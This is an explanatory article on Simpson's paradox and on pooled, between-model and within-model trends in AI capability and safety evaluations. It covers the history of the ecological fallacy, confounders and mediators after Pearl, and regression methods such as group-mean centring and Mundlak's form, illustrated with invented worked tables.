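# Pooled and within-model trends in AI capability and safety evaluations

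## What pooled and within-model trends are

A pooled trend is the slope or correlation that appears when an analyst combines the results of many AI models and ignores which model each result came from. It can run in the opposite direction to the trend within every individual model. The psychologist Ellen Hamaker explained this pattern in a 2012 chapter using the example of typing. Fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow typists because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but any one typist who speeds up makes more errors.

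Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, simulated the example with 50 typists, each measured 50 times. Across the typists on a single occasion, the correlation between speed and typos was −0.70. Within individual typists, the correlations clustered around +0.3. Kurz chose the inputs, so the figures show only that such data can exist, but research on real people supports both trends. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, report that faster people are generally more accurate, while a given person loses accuracy by going faster. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, attribute the opposite trends to a third variable, typing ability, which differs between people but doesn't change when one person speeds up.

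### What an evaluation records

With AI, the models take the place of the typists and the tests take the place of the typing sessions. A model evaluation is a test in which someone gives a model a set of tasks under stated conditions and scores the output. Evaluations can measure capability, such as the share of mathematics problems a model solves, or safety, such as the share of dangerous requests it refuses.

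Each row of results has five entries: the snapshot, configuration, task, run and score. The snapshot is the set of model weights being tested. Weights are numbers produced by training, and those in a snapshot do not change after release. The configuration is everything around the snapshot that the tester can set: the prompt, the tools the model may use, safeguards such as content filters, and the reasoning budget, which limits how much text the model may produce while working towards an answer. The task is the problem the model is given, and a run is one attempt at it. Testers often make several runs because most models choose their words partly at random and may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The score is the mark for the run.

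Published tables often average over many runs and tasks, as in these invented results for two snapshots on the same algebra problems:

| Snapshot | Configuration (reasoning budget) | Task | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 words | algebra set | 200 | 52% |
| A | 2,000 words | algebra set | 200 | 49% |
| B | 4,000 words | algebra set | 200 | 74% |
| B | 8,000 words | algebra set | 200 | 70% |

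The set of models in a comparison is its panel, and this panel has two members. Developers also release successive versions of a model under one public name. These versions form a model line, and each one is a separate snapshot.

### Four trends to tell apart

A straight line fitted to all four rows rises by about 3 percentage points for every extra 1,000 words of reasoning. That is the pooled trend, and on its own it suggests that more reasoning helps.

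The between-model effect is how models' average results vary with their average value of some variable. Snapshot B averages 72% at 6,000 words and snapshot A averages 50.5% at 1,500 words, so the model with the larger budgets also scores higher. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a between-model effect across 38 models. The share of a model's logical errors that a theory of human reasoning predicts rose with model strength, with a correlation of 0.36. Each model contributes one data point, so the pooled trend and the between-model effect are the same. These data don't show what would change any one model's errors.

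The within-model effect is how one snapshot's results change as a setting, task or context changes. In the invented table, doubling the budget lowers A's score by three points and B's by four. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested eight models on 18 forced-choice dilemmas, then repeated the test with the dilemmas translated into English and nothing else changed. A model's answer probabilities moved by about 0.20 on average.

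The within-line trend is the change in results from one version of a model line to the next. *The One-Word Census* (2026) tests whether models' tendency to give the same answers as other models changes within a line. Pooling the lines could create a false trend over time if the developers whose models conform most had released more of the recent ones, so the paper compares each model only with others in its own line. Across 58 models in six lines, later releases tended to give less surprising answers. The correlation between how surprising the answers were and release order was −0.27, and shuffling the order at random within the lines produced a result that strong only about 4% of the time. A within-line trend still compares different snapshots, so it does not show a within-model effect, which is a change in how one fixed snapshot behaves when a tester changes the settings.

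The pooled trend is a mix of the average within-model trend and the between-model trend. *Intra-individual versus inter-individual variation* (Hamaker, 2024) describes the correlation across people on a single occasion in the same way, as a mix of the average within-person result and the between-person result. The weight of each part depends on whether the variable, here the reasoning budget, differs more between models or between settings of the same model. In the invented table, most of the variation is between models A and B, so the between-model trend dominates.

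### How statisticians came to the problem

Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903 described associations that change when an analyst divides a population, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021). In 1939, the psychologist E. L. Thorndike warned against assuming that correlations found for groups also hold for the people in them. The sociologist W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) gave the demonstration that had lasting influence, using data from the 1930 United States census.

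Sociologists of the time often had no data on individuals, so they correlated percentages for districts or states and drew conclusions about individuals from the results. Robinson had both kinds of data for the same people, those aged ten and over. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 between the percentages for the 48 states, and 0.946 between those for the nine large census divisions.

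His second example changed sign. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the country, about 10% against 3%, and the correlation among individuals was accordingly positive, at 0.118. Across states it was −0.526: the more immigrants a state had, the lower its illiteracy. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native population read well. (Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian showed in 2011 that the state figures contained a data error. The corrected correlation is −0.46, which leaves the argument intact.)

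This example is easy to misapply to AI models because the individual correlation in Robinson's paper covers everyone in the country at once, so it corresponds to a pooled trend over all runs of all models. The correlation between state percentages corresponds to the between-model effect. The within-model effect corresponds to a third quantity, the correlation among people who live in the same area, which can differ from both. For example, 3.7% of Black residents and 3.5% of white residents in the Middle Atlantic division were illiterate, while the national rates were 16% and 3%.

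The mistake was later named the "ecological fallacy". Kurz finds the first use of the term in a 1958 paper by the sociologist Hanan Selvin; "ecological" refers to the areas where people live. The fallacy is inferring effects on individuals from group averages. With AI models, a reader commits it by concluding from a chart of model averages that a larger reasoning budget will raise a particular model's score.

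Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, describes a pack of cards that a baby has played with, leaving some of them dirty. Among the dirty cards, a smaller share of the red cards than of the black ones are court cards (king, queen or knave), and the same is true among the clean cards. The difference vanishes when the two piles are combined, because red and black have the same share of court cards in a full pack. Simpson then relabels the same numbers as a medical trial. Among men, 62% of treated patients and 57% of untreated patients survived; among women, 44% and 40% did. For men and women combined, survival was 50% with or without the treatment.

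The combined table gives the sensible answer for the cards but not for the patients, since a treatment that benefits both men and women is not worthless. The numbers are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can determine which table to use.

In this example, combining the groups removes the association but does not reverse it. Statisticians nevertheless named the whole family of cases Simpson's paradox, though many writers now use the name mainly for reversals, in which the pooled trend has the opposite sign to the trend within every group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from early Covid-19 data, in which a larger share of patients died in Italy than in China overall, but a larger share died in China within every age group. The overall rates differed in this way because of the age mix of the patients. This is a composition effect, a change in an average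 caused by which cases it includes rather than by a change in any of them.

### Exaggeration, hiding and reversal

A pooled trend may have the right sign but be too large. *The One-Word Census* shows that this can happen even within model lines, because a line such as Claude or Gemini includes both small, cheap models and flagships, with their releases interleaved. When the researchers compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation shrank from −0.27 to −0.12, a value chance could easily produce. Some lines, including Grok at −0.60, still showed a clear decline within a size class, but the overall figure made the decline look general.

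A pooled trend can also hide trends within the groups. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation*, imagine a study that finds no relation across people between coffee and nervousness, although every participant is more nervous on days when they drink more coffee. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) gives an example from AI safety, where the groups are contexts rather than models. It tests whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The pooled analysis showed no such spillover, but when the questions were separated by context, bias had grown significantly worse in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

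Reversal is the most dangerous of these outcomes for anyone acting on the chart. Kievit and colleagues distinguish decisions that are wrong in degree from those that are wrong in kind. Overestimating a real benefit leads someone to spend too much on something that helps, but getting the sign wrong leads them to fund something harmful.

How often reversals happen is hard to say. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation of random two-by-two tables for two groups, in which 1.67% of cases showed a full reversal. That figure is a weak guide to AI evaluations, because model panels are not random tables. If stronger models tend to receive larger reasoning budgets and also score higher for other reasons, the conditions for a reversal already exist. Kievit and colleagues expect Simpson's paradox most where a researcher uses data at one level to draw conclusions about another, for instance using differences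 between people to infer changes within a person.

### Why both numbers can be right

Pooled and within-model analyses of the same data can disagree even when the data are perfect and neither analysis contains a mistake, because they measure each result against a different reference point. Hamaker and Hoekstra explain that a correlation within one person compares each observation with that person's own average, while a correlation across people compares it with the group's average. In the invented table, snapshot B scores 70% with its largest budget, which is below B's own average of 72% but well above the panel's average of 61%. The result therefore correctly counts against long reasoning in the within-model comparison and in its favour in the pooled one. A disagreement can also come from a mistake or from chance, which can reverse a trend in small samples, and model panels are often small.

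Models can keep the same ranking across test conditions even when their scores change. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, changing the language changed every model's answers, but Anthropic's Opus model still made less concentrated choices than its smaller Haiku model. Results in either language were therefore enough to tell which of the two had more concentrated preferences, but predicting how either model would answer in English required the English results.

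Between-individual and within-individual results can stand in for each other only under certain conditions. Borsboom and Haslbeck describe the best-known account of these conditions, by the psychologist Peter Molenaar. His requirement, which he called ergodicity, is that each individual's results show no drift over time and that the same process generates every individual's results. People rarely meet it. An AI snapshot comes fairly close to meeting the first condition because its weights are fixed. Most panels of models fail the second because developers train their models on different data, at different sizes and by different methods. For these panels, even a perfectly measured between-model effect does not establish how a change of setting will affect a given snapshot. The slope alone also cannot show whether either trend reflects a cause.

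## Choosing the unit and the comparison a decision needs

Evaluation results form a hierarchy, from the developer through the model line, snapshot, configuration and task down to the single run. Researchers use "within" at every level, and its meaning changes with the level.

| "Within one..." | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model lines and snapshots | The company |
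| Model line | Snapshots | The company and the public name |
| Snapshot | Configurations | The weights |
| Configuration | Tasks | The weights and settings |
| Task | Runs | The weights, settings and problem |

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human-rights scenarios, compares models within the Claude and Gemini families. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on safety. These are two different model snapshots, so the difference is not a within-model effect.

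In *Brittlebench* (2026), "within" refers to a single test question, which the researchers altered in several ways to see how often a model's answer went from right to wrong. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) separates variation between languages from variation within a language, both of which occur inside one model. The phrase "within-group variation" could describe any of these cases, so a study has to state which level it means. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues specify that their unit is one recorded version of a model, and they also resample whole developers to allow for similarities among models from the same company.

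Even the word "model" can refer to one snapshot or to many. A developer can change the snapshot behind a product without changing the product's name. European law can also treat many snapshots as one model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), anything the original provider does to a model after its large training run, including fine-tuning, counts as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power.

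Tasks also complicate the hierarchy, because most evaluations give every snapshot the same ones. Statisticians call this design crossed, as opposed to nested, where each snapshot would have its own tasks. *DEPART* (2026), for example, tests every model on the same benchmarks in the same languages. An analyst can then check whether a language is hard for all models or only for some, which would be impossible if each model had its own languages.

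The level also determines what counts as a large sample. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes errors that shrink with more data from the effects of choices, which do not. Adding test questions, prompt wordings and repeat runs reduces the error from each, but it doesn't reduce the effect of the choice of model or scoring method, which testers can see only by trying several. A thousand runs of two snapshots give a precise comparison of those two, but the sample size for any claim about models in general is still two.

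Repeat runs may also capture little of the variation in a dataset. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), differences between whole reruns accounted for 0.6% of the variance in the comparison of models. Most of the rest came from question difficulty and from which models did well on which questions and benchmarks. About a quarter remained unexplained, which would include any luck on individual questions.

### Which comparison each decision needs

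| Decision | Comparison it needs | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the next frontier release | Between models: the best snapshots at each date, in order of release | Using a panel that leaves out part of the frontier |
| Choosing among today's models | Between models: each candidate on the buyer's own tasks, in the configuration the buyer will use | Choosing by a trend line when the candidates' own scores are available |
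| Raising one model's reasoning budget | Within one snapshot: the same tasks at several budgets | Reading the effect off a chart of many models |
| Upgrading to the next version | Within one line: old and new snapshots on the same tasks and settings | Assuming that the industry's average improvement applies to this line |
| Setting a rule for all developers | Between models to decide whom the rule covers; within many developers to estimate what it will change | Treating a good indicator of risk as a cause of risk |

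A forecast needs a pattern that will continue, whatever its cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to four measures of capability and compares how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. Knowing a model's family can still make a forecast more accurate. *Sloth* (2024) describes an earlier method that ignores families when making predictions, which makes it less accurate but lets it cover families that are not in its data.

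The evidence needed for a rule that applies to all developers depends on the rule's purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute above 10^23 operations, combined with an ability to generate language, images or video, helps identify the models that the general-purpose AI rules cover. For this purpose, training compute (the total calculation used to train a model) only has to correlate with general ability across models. A rule that capped compute to make models safer would need evidence that changing a developer's compute changes the safety of its models.

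### Why statistics alone cannot choose the trend

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, uses an example of 80 patients to explain the difference between seeing that two things go together and changing one of them:

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 recovered (60%) | 7 of 10 recovered (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 recovered (20%) | 9 of 30 recovered (30%) |
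| Everyone | 20 of 40 recovered (50%) | 16 of 40 recovered (40%) |

The drug seems to help patients overall while harming both men and women. Men recovered more often with or without the drug and were also more likely to take it, which made the drug look effective. The separate rows for men and women are therefore the right ones to use. Half of the patients are men, so the expected recovery rate would be (60% + 20%) / 2 = 40% if everyone took the drug and (70% + 30%) / 2 = 50% if nobody did.

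Now suppose the numbers stay the same, but the top row contains patients with low blood pressure after treatment, the second row contains those with high blood pressure, and the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure. The drug has moved people into the healthier row, which holds 30 of the 40 treated patients but only 10 of the 40 untreated ones. Comparing patients with equal blood pressure leaves out this benefit. If the treated and untreated patients were otherwise alike, the combined results in the bottom row are the right ones to use, and they show that the drug raises recovery by 10 percentage points.

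Sex in the first version is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Blood pressure in the second is a mediator, a variable through which the cause produces its effect. Pearl shows that both versions can generate exactly the same data, as with Simpson's cards and patients. The analyst therefore needs knowledge from outside the data, such as that drugs do not change a patient's sex.

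That fact also explains why the first version seems paradoxical. Pearl cites a theorem that if an action makes an outcome more likely in every group without changing the groups' relative sizes, it must also make the outcome more likely in the whole population. A drug can't change how many patients are men, so it can't harm both sexes and still help the population overall. But because a drug can change how many patients have high blood pressure, it can have a real overall benefit even when results are worse in each blood pressure group.

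To decide whether to split the data by a variable, Pearl draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A back-door path is a route between the supposed cause and the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the cause, as in drug ← sex → recovery. Under the back-door criterion, splitting by a variable gives the right answer if the variable blocks every back-door path and the cause does not affect it.

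Splitting the data by as many variables as possible does not replace the diagram, because each added variable can reverse the result and the data do not show where to stop. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again within every combination of age and parental income.

Choosing a reasoning budget is easier than most decisions because the tester can set the budget directly. If the tester runs one snapshot on the same tasks at several budgets, nothing about the model or the tasks influences which budget each run gets, so there is no back-door path to block. Nobody can assign training compute or a safety policy to existing models in this way.

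### Safety training as a confounder

The drug table can also describe AI models if each patient represents a model snapshot and recovery means passing a safety test. The left column then holds snapshots with high capability scores, the right column holds those with low scores, and the first two rows represent two developers. The first developer does extensive safety training, which also teaches its models to follow instructions and so raises their capability scores.

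In the pooled data, 50% of the more capable snapshots pass the safety test, compared with 40% of the less capable ones. Within each developer, the pass rate is 10 percentage points lower for the more capable snapshots. If the developers' safety training is the only confounder, the within-developer comparison shows the effect of capability on safety, and the pooled trend has the wrong sign.

Published results often fit both readings. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate computers, finds that models that follow instructions better also tend to act more safely, most clearly among proprietary models. It suggests instruction following, reasoning and safety tuning as the likely reasons. The first two are parts of capability, but safety tuning is a developer's choice and could produce the trend even if capability had no effect on safety. A correlation across models can't show how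 much each contributes.

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, treat the base model as a confounder in data from a public leaderboard, which held scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks. A base model is a trained network that other people adapt by further training, called fine-tuning. Many of the models on the leaderboard were adapted from the same few base models. Among the eight most common base models, five produced families with nearly the same pattern of scores across benchmarks, while the other three differed markedly. When the researchers hid some of the scores of models built on Qwen2.5-14B, they predicted the hidden scores more accurately from that family alone than from the whole leaderboard.

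Comparing models within a developer removes only the influences that all of its models share. If a company improves its safety training with every release, its newer models will be both more capable and better trained for safety, so comparisons within the company will still confound the two. A company may also give its most capable models extra safety training because they are more dangerous. In that case the training is partly a result of capability, and holding it fixed would hide part of capability's effect.

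### Capability as a mediator

Suppose instead that the left column of the table holds snapshots trained with a lot of compute and the right column those trained with little. The first two rows are now high and low capability. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) gives the relationship within a family as a straight line between capability and the logarithm of compute. (Across families the line breaks down, because some developers get more capability from the same compute.)

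In this version, 30 of the 40 high-compute snapshots are highly capable, compared with 10 of the 40 low-compute ones, and highly capable snapshots pass the safety test more often. Extra compute raises the pass rate by 10 points overall. An analyst who controls for capability compares only snapshots with similar capability and finds that compute lowers the pass rate by 10 points. That figure leaves out compute's main effect, which is to raise capability, so it's the wrong one for predicting what would happen if developers used more compute.

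A regulator that already tests every model's capability might use the narrower figure to judge whether compute carries additional risk that those tests would miss. But the figure is reliable only if nothing else influences both capability and safety, and safety training may well influence both. If a high-compute model is weak, something else probably limited its capability, perhaps a lack of training that would also have made it safer. Comparing it with a low-compute model of equal capability makes compute look more dangerous than it is. If both causal stories apply, it is better to compare models from the same developer without holding capability fixed.

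### When splitting the data misleads

Fairness researchers have studied the limits of splitting results in the most detail. Their standard method is the disaggregated evaluation, which *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) defines as assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. Splitting can expose harm, as it did in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*.

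Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, show that unequal scores are weak evidence of unfairness. Even the best possible predictor will generally score differently across groups if the groups contain different mixes of easy and hard cases. The paper therefore recommends a second calculation alongside the usual split. For a group *a*, the adjusted gap is

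T(*a*) = average score in group *a* − average score in the whole population, reweighted to match group *a*'s mix of cases.

If the adjusted gap is zero, the mix of cases accounts for the difference. What "mix" should mean again depends on the causal diagram. Matching people on recorded characteristics works when those characteristics predict the outcome in the same way in every group, and generally fails when they don't. In Californian census data, matching explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for predictions of income than for predictions of enrolment in public health insurance. A poor predictor can also have an adjusted gap of zero, so the check can miss poor performance.

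The paper's more serious warning is about selected samples. In one simulation, both a person's group and their outcome affect the chance of entering the data. The sample keeps 80% of people without the outcome in either group, but among people with the outcome it keeps 50% in one group and 25% in the other. If two people, one from each group, both truly have a 50% risk, the best model fitted to this sample would put their risks at about 38% and 24%. Its predictions would match the sample in both groups, so checking each group separately would not reveal the error. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that neither splitting nor adjustment is dependable here without explicit assumptions about how the selection happened.

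Selection can create a trend within groups. *How causal perspectives can inform neuroscience data analysis* (2025) gives an example from sport. Attacking and defending skill may be unrelated in the population, but they appear to trade off among professional players, because a player who is weak at one needs to be strong at the other to turn professional. Similarly, if an AI company releases only models whose capability and safety scores add up to a high enough total, its released models would show a trade-off even if the two scores were unrelated among all the models it trained. Splitting the data by developer would not remove this trade-off, and pooling developers with different release standards could hide it.

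Testers can introduce selection too. The safety rates in *LPS-Bench* count only runs that ended in a clear safe or unsafe verdict, and leave out those in which the agent failed to carry out the task. Weaker models may fail more often, so the comparison may cover a smaller share of their behaviour.

Release decisions also affect forecasts. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a different account, in which progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks adding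 the internal models to the panel rules out that account.

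## Splitting a pooled slope into between-model and within-model parts

Once a decision has settled which comparison matters, the analyst still has to extract it from a table that mixes the two. For a straight line fitted by least squares, the usual method, which minimises the squared vertical distances from the points to the line, the mixture follows an exact rule:

pooled slope = η² × between slope + (1 − η²) × within slope

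The between slope is the slope of the line through the models' averages, and the within slope is the average slope inside the models. The predictor is the variable on the horizontal axis, such as the reasoning budget. The weight η² ("eta squared") is the share of the predictor's variance that lies between models. It is 0 when every model has the same average budget and 1 when each model has only one budget. *X Matters Too* (*Methodology*, 2023) calls the confusion from ignoring the rule the "blended slope" problem. It warns that researchers may overlook the problem if they check only whether the outcome clusters by group, because clustering in the predictor also matters.

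### Why the rule holds

Let *x* be the budget of a run and *y* its score. Write x̄ and ȳ for the averages over all runs, and x̄ₘ and ȳₘ for the averages over the runs of one model, *m*. The distance of any run's budget from the overall average has two parts:

x − x̄ = (x − x̄ₘ) + (x̄ₘ − x̄)

The part in the first bracket is the run's distance from its own model's average, and the rest is that model's distance from the overall average. Squaring both sides and adding up over all runs gives

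Σ(x − x̄)² = Σ(x − x̄ₘ)² + Σ(x̄ₘ − x̄)²

The cross-product of the two brackets sums to zero because x̄ₘ − x̄ is the same for every run of a model and the runs' distances from that model's average add up to zero. We call these three sums Txx, Wxx and Bxx, for total, within and between. The same argument applies to the products of budget and score, so Txy = Wxy + Bxy, where Txy is the sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) and the other two follow the same pattern.

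A least-squares slope is a sum of products divided by a sum of squares. The pooled slope is therefore Txy / Txx, the within slope is Wxy / Wxx and the between slope is Bxy / Bxx. Substituting gives

Txy / Txx = (Bxx / Txx) × (Bxy / Bxx) + (Wxx / Txx) × (Wxy / Wxx)

The fraction Bxx / Txx is η², and Wxx / Txx is 1 − η². The rule is arithmetic, so it holds for any table in which the budget varies both between and within models, even if a straight line fits the data poorly or the runs are not a random sample.

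The sums affect how much each model counts. In the between slope, a model with 200 runs has four times the weight of a model with 50, so a line fitted to a chart with one dot per model may have a slightly different slope. In the within slope, a model's weight depends on how widely its budgets are spread, and a model with only one budget contributes nothing.

### Nine results from three models

Suppose testers run three models at three reasoning budgets each and record the unsafe-action rate, the share of runs in which the model takes an action the testers classed as unsafe. The budgets are in thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. All the numbers are invented.

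| Model | Budget | Unsafe-action rate | Budget minus model's average | Rate minus model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20% | −1 | −2 |
| A | 2 | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 24% | +1 | +2 |
| B | 4 | 12% | −1 | −2 |
| B | 5 | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 16% | +1 | +2 |
| C | 7 | 4% | −1 | −2 |
| C | 8 | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 8% | +1 | +2 |

The within slope comes from the last two columns. The squared budget distances add up to 2 for each model, so Wxx = 6. The products of the two columns add up to 4 for each model, so Wxy = 12. The within slope is 12 / 6 = +2, so each extra thousand tokens raises a model's unsafe-action rate by 2 percentage points.

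The between slope comes from the averages, which are 2 and 22% for A, 5 and 14% for B, and 8 and 6% for C. The overall averages are 5 and 14%. Each model has three runs, so

Bxx = 3 × [(−3)² + 0² + 3²] = 54

Bxy = 3 × [(−3 × 8) + (0 × 0) + (3 × −8)] = −144

and the between slope is −144 / 54 = −2.67. Adding the pieces gives Txx = 60 and Txy = −132, so the pooled slope is −132 / 60 = −2.2. The share of the budget variance that lies between models is 54 / 60 = 0.9, and the rule gives the same answer:

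0.9 × (−2.67) + 0.1 × 2 = −2.4 + 0.2 = −2.2

An operator who relied on the pooled line would expect model B to become 4.4 points safer when its budget goes from 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, but in the table B becomes 4 points less safe.

A reversal requires the two slopes to have opposite signs and the between part to be larger in magnitude than the within part, as it is here (2.4 against 0.2). The sizes of the two parts depend partly on the budgets the testers choose. If they ran all three models at 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 tokens, and each model continued along its own line, the rates would be 28, 30 and 32% for A, 14, 16 and 18% for B, and 0, 2 and 4% for C. Every model would then have the same average budget, so η² would be 0 and the pooled slope would equal the within slope of +2.

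Partial overlap is less helpful. With budgets of 4 to 6 thousand tokens for A, 5 to 7 for B and 6 to 8 for C, η² falls to 0.5, but the pooled slope gets worse, at −5. The models' average rates are still 28, 16 and 4%, but their average budgets are now only a thousand tokens apart, so the between-model slope has steepened to −12. A low η² therefore does not guarantee a small distortion.

The within slope is an average across models, so it can hide differences between them. If C's rates ran 8, 6 and 4% instead of 4, 6 and 8%, C would become safer with more reasoning while A and B became less safe. The within slope would still be positive, falling from +2 to +0.67, and the pooled slope would change only from −2.2 to −2.33. Neither figure gives C's own slope, which an operator of C would need.

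### Recovering both slopes from one regression

Hamaker and Grasman (2015), in *To center or not to center?*, set out how to estimate the two slopes together. The analyst calculates each model's average budget, subtracts it from the budget of each of that model's runs, and enters the difference and the average as separate predictors. Statisticians call the subtraction centring on group means. For the nine results, the fitted equation is

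rate = 27.33 + 2 × (budget − model's average budget) − 2.67 × (model's average budget)

For B's smallest budget, this gives 27.33 − 2 − 13.33 = 12%, as in the table. The fit is perfect only because the invented averages lie exactly on a line. Real data would not fit exactly, but least squares would still give the within and between slopes as the two coefficients. The centred budget sums to zero within each model, so it is uncorrelated with any variable that is constant within each model, and leaving out either term would not change the other's coefficient.

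Centring is needed even in a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each group its own baseline. Hamaker and Grasman simulated data with a true within slope of 0.3 and a between slope of 1. Mixed-effects models estimated the within slope as 0.30 with centring and as 0.32 to 0.49 without it.

Centring biases the estimated slope when the predictor is the outcome at the previous step. An evaluator might ask, for example, whether an AI agent that has just taken an unsafe action is more likely to take another. Hamaker and Grasman studied the equivalent question about people's moods, where a bad day may carry over into the next. With a true carry-over of 0.3 and 20 observations per person, centring produced an estimate of about 0.23. The shortfall shrank to about 0.03 with 50 observations per person and 0.01 with 100, but adding more people did not reduce it. For agents, longer runs of each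 model would reduce the bias, while adding more models would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

### Mundlak's form

The economist Yair Mundlak reached an equivalent equation from a different direction. Mundlak (1978), in *On the Pooling of Time Series and Cross Section Data*, was writing about panels, in which economists observe the same firms or people repeatedly. His form leaves the predictor as it is and adds the group's average next to it:

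rate = 27.33 + 2 × budget − 4.67 × (model's average budget)

Multiplying out the bracket in the centred equation gives this version. The coefficient on the budget is again the within slope. The extra coefficient is the between slope minus the within slope, −2.67 − 2 = −4.67. When two models run at the same budget, the one whose average budget is a thousand tokens higher has an unsafe-action rate 4.67 points lower. Giving a model more tokens would not produce this difference, because the coefficient reflects which models received the large budgets.

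The extra coefficient also measures how badly pooling misleads, since the rule can be rewritten as

pooled slope = within slope + η² × (between slope − within slope)

which for the nine results is 2 + 0.9 × (−4.67) = −2.2. If the extra coefficient is zero, the pooled, between and within slopes are all equal and nothing is lost by pooling. Stata, a company that makes statistical software, describes a test of exactly that hypothesis on its blog. Failing to reject it is weak reassurance when a panel has only a handful of models, because the between slope is then too uncertain for the test to detect much.

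Economists at the time had two ways to analyse panel data. They could give each firm a fixed baseline, which leaves only the within-firm variation, or treat the baselines as random draws, which mixes in differences between firms. Lee (1978), in *On the Issues of Fixed Effects vs. Random Effects Econometric Models*, reports that Mundlak considered the choice artificial. The random version went wrong because it ignored any link between a firm's baseline and its predictors. Once an analyst adds each firm's averages of the predictors to represent that link, both methods give the within-firm slope.

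Lee thought this went too far, for two reasons. If the baselines have no connection to the predictor, the random version gives a different and more precise answer, because it can legitimately use the differences between firms. A baseline may also depend on an omitted variable that the averages do not capture. The first objection has limited force for AI models, since a panel in which stronger models get larger budgets is the case Mundlak had in mind. The second applies fully to anyone interpreting the between slope.

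Lee also pointed out that fixed baselines absorb everything that stays constant for a unit. In a panel of AI snapshots, that includes size, developer and release date, so a regression with a separate baseline for every snapshot can't estimate their effects. Mundlak's form can include these variables without changing the coefficient on the budget.

In *The Role of the Propensity Score in Fixed Effect Models*, Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2018) confirm that least squares gives the same within coefficient whether the analyst adds group averages or a separate baseline for each group. They caution that this standard method adjusts for differences between groups only linearly and only through group averages, which may not be enough to make the groups comparable. Neither form corrects for factors that vary with the budget within a model. If testers gave the largest budgets to the hardest tasks, for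 example, the within slope would mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of difficulty.

### Correlations, ranks and yes-or-no outcomes

Many evaluations publish correlations and no slopes. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation follows a similar rule with different weights, because the spread of the scores now matters as well as the spread of the predictor:

pooled correlation = between correlation × √(η²x × η²y) + within correlation × √((1 − η²x) × (1 − η²y))

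Here η²x is the share of the predictor's variance that lies between models, and η²y is the same share for the score. In the nine-result example, η²x is 0.90 and η²y is 0.94. The between-model correlation is −1 and the within-model correlation is +1, so the pooled correlation is −0.92 + 0.08 = −0.84. A page of textbook corrections at the University of Oxford credits the formula to Robinson's 1950 paper on ecological correlations.

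The rule is only approximate for rank correlations. A Spearman correlation uses each value's rank instead of the value itself, which makes it less sensitive to extreme values. In *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024) rank every observation against all the others for the pooled correlation, only against its own group for the within-group correlation, and rank the groups' medians for the between-group correlation. Because these are three separate rankings, the parts do not add up exactly to the pooled correlation. In their simulations, the weighted sum of the parts was generally close to the pooled correlation. As expected, the pooled correlation followed the between-group one when most of the variation in rank lay between groups, and the within-group one when little did.

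The rule also fails for logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a run was unsafe. Analysts often prefer it to a straight line because a line can predict rates below 0% or above 100%. Model C's line in the example would fall below 0% at any budget under 5,000 tokens. Logistic regression avoids this by working with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.

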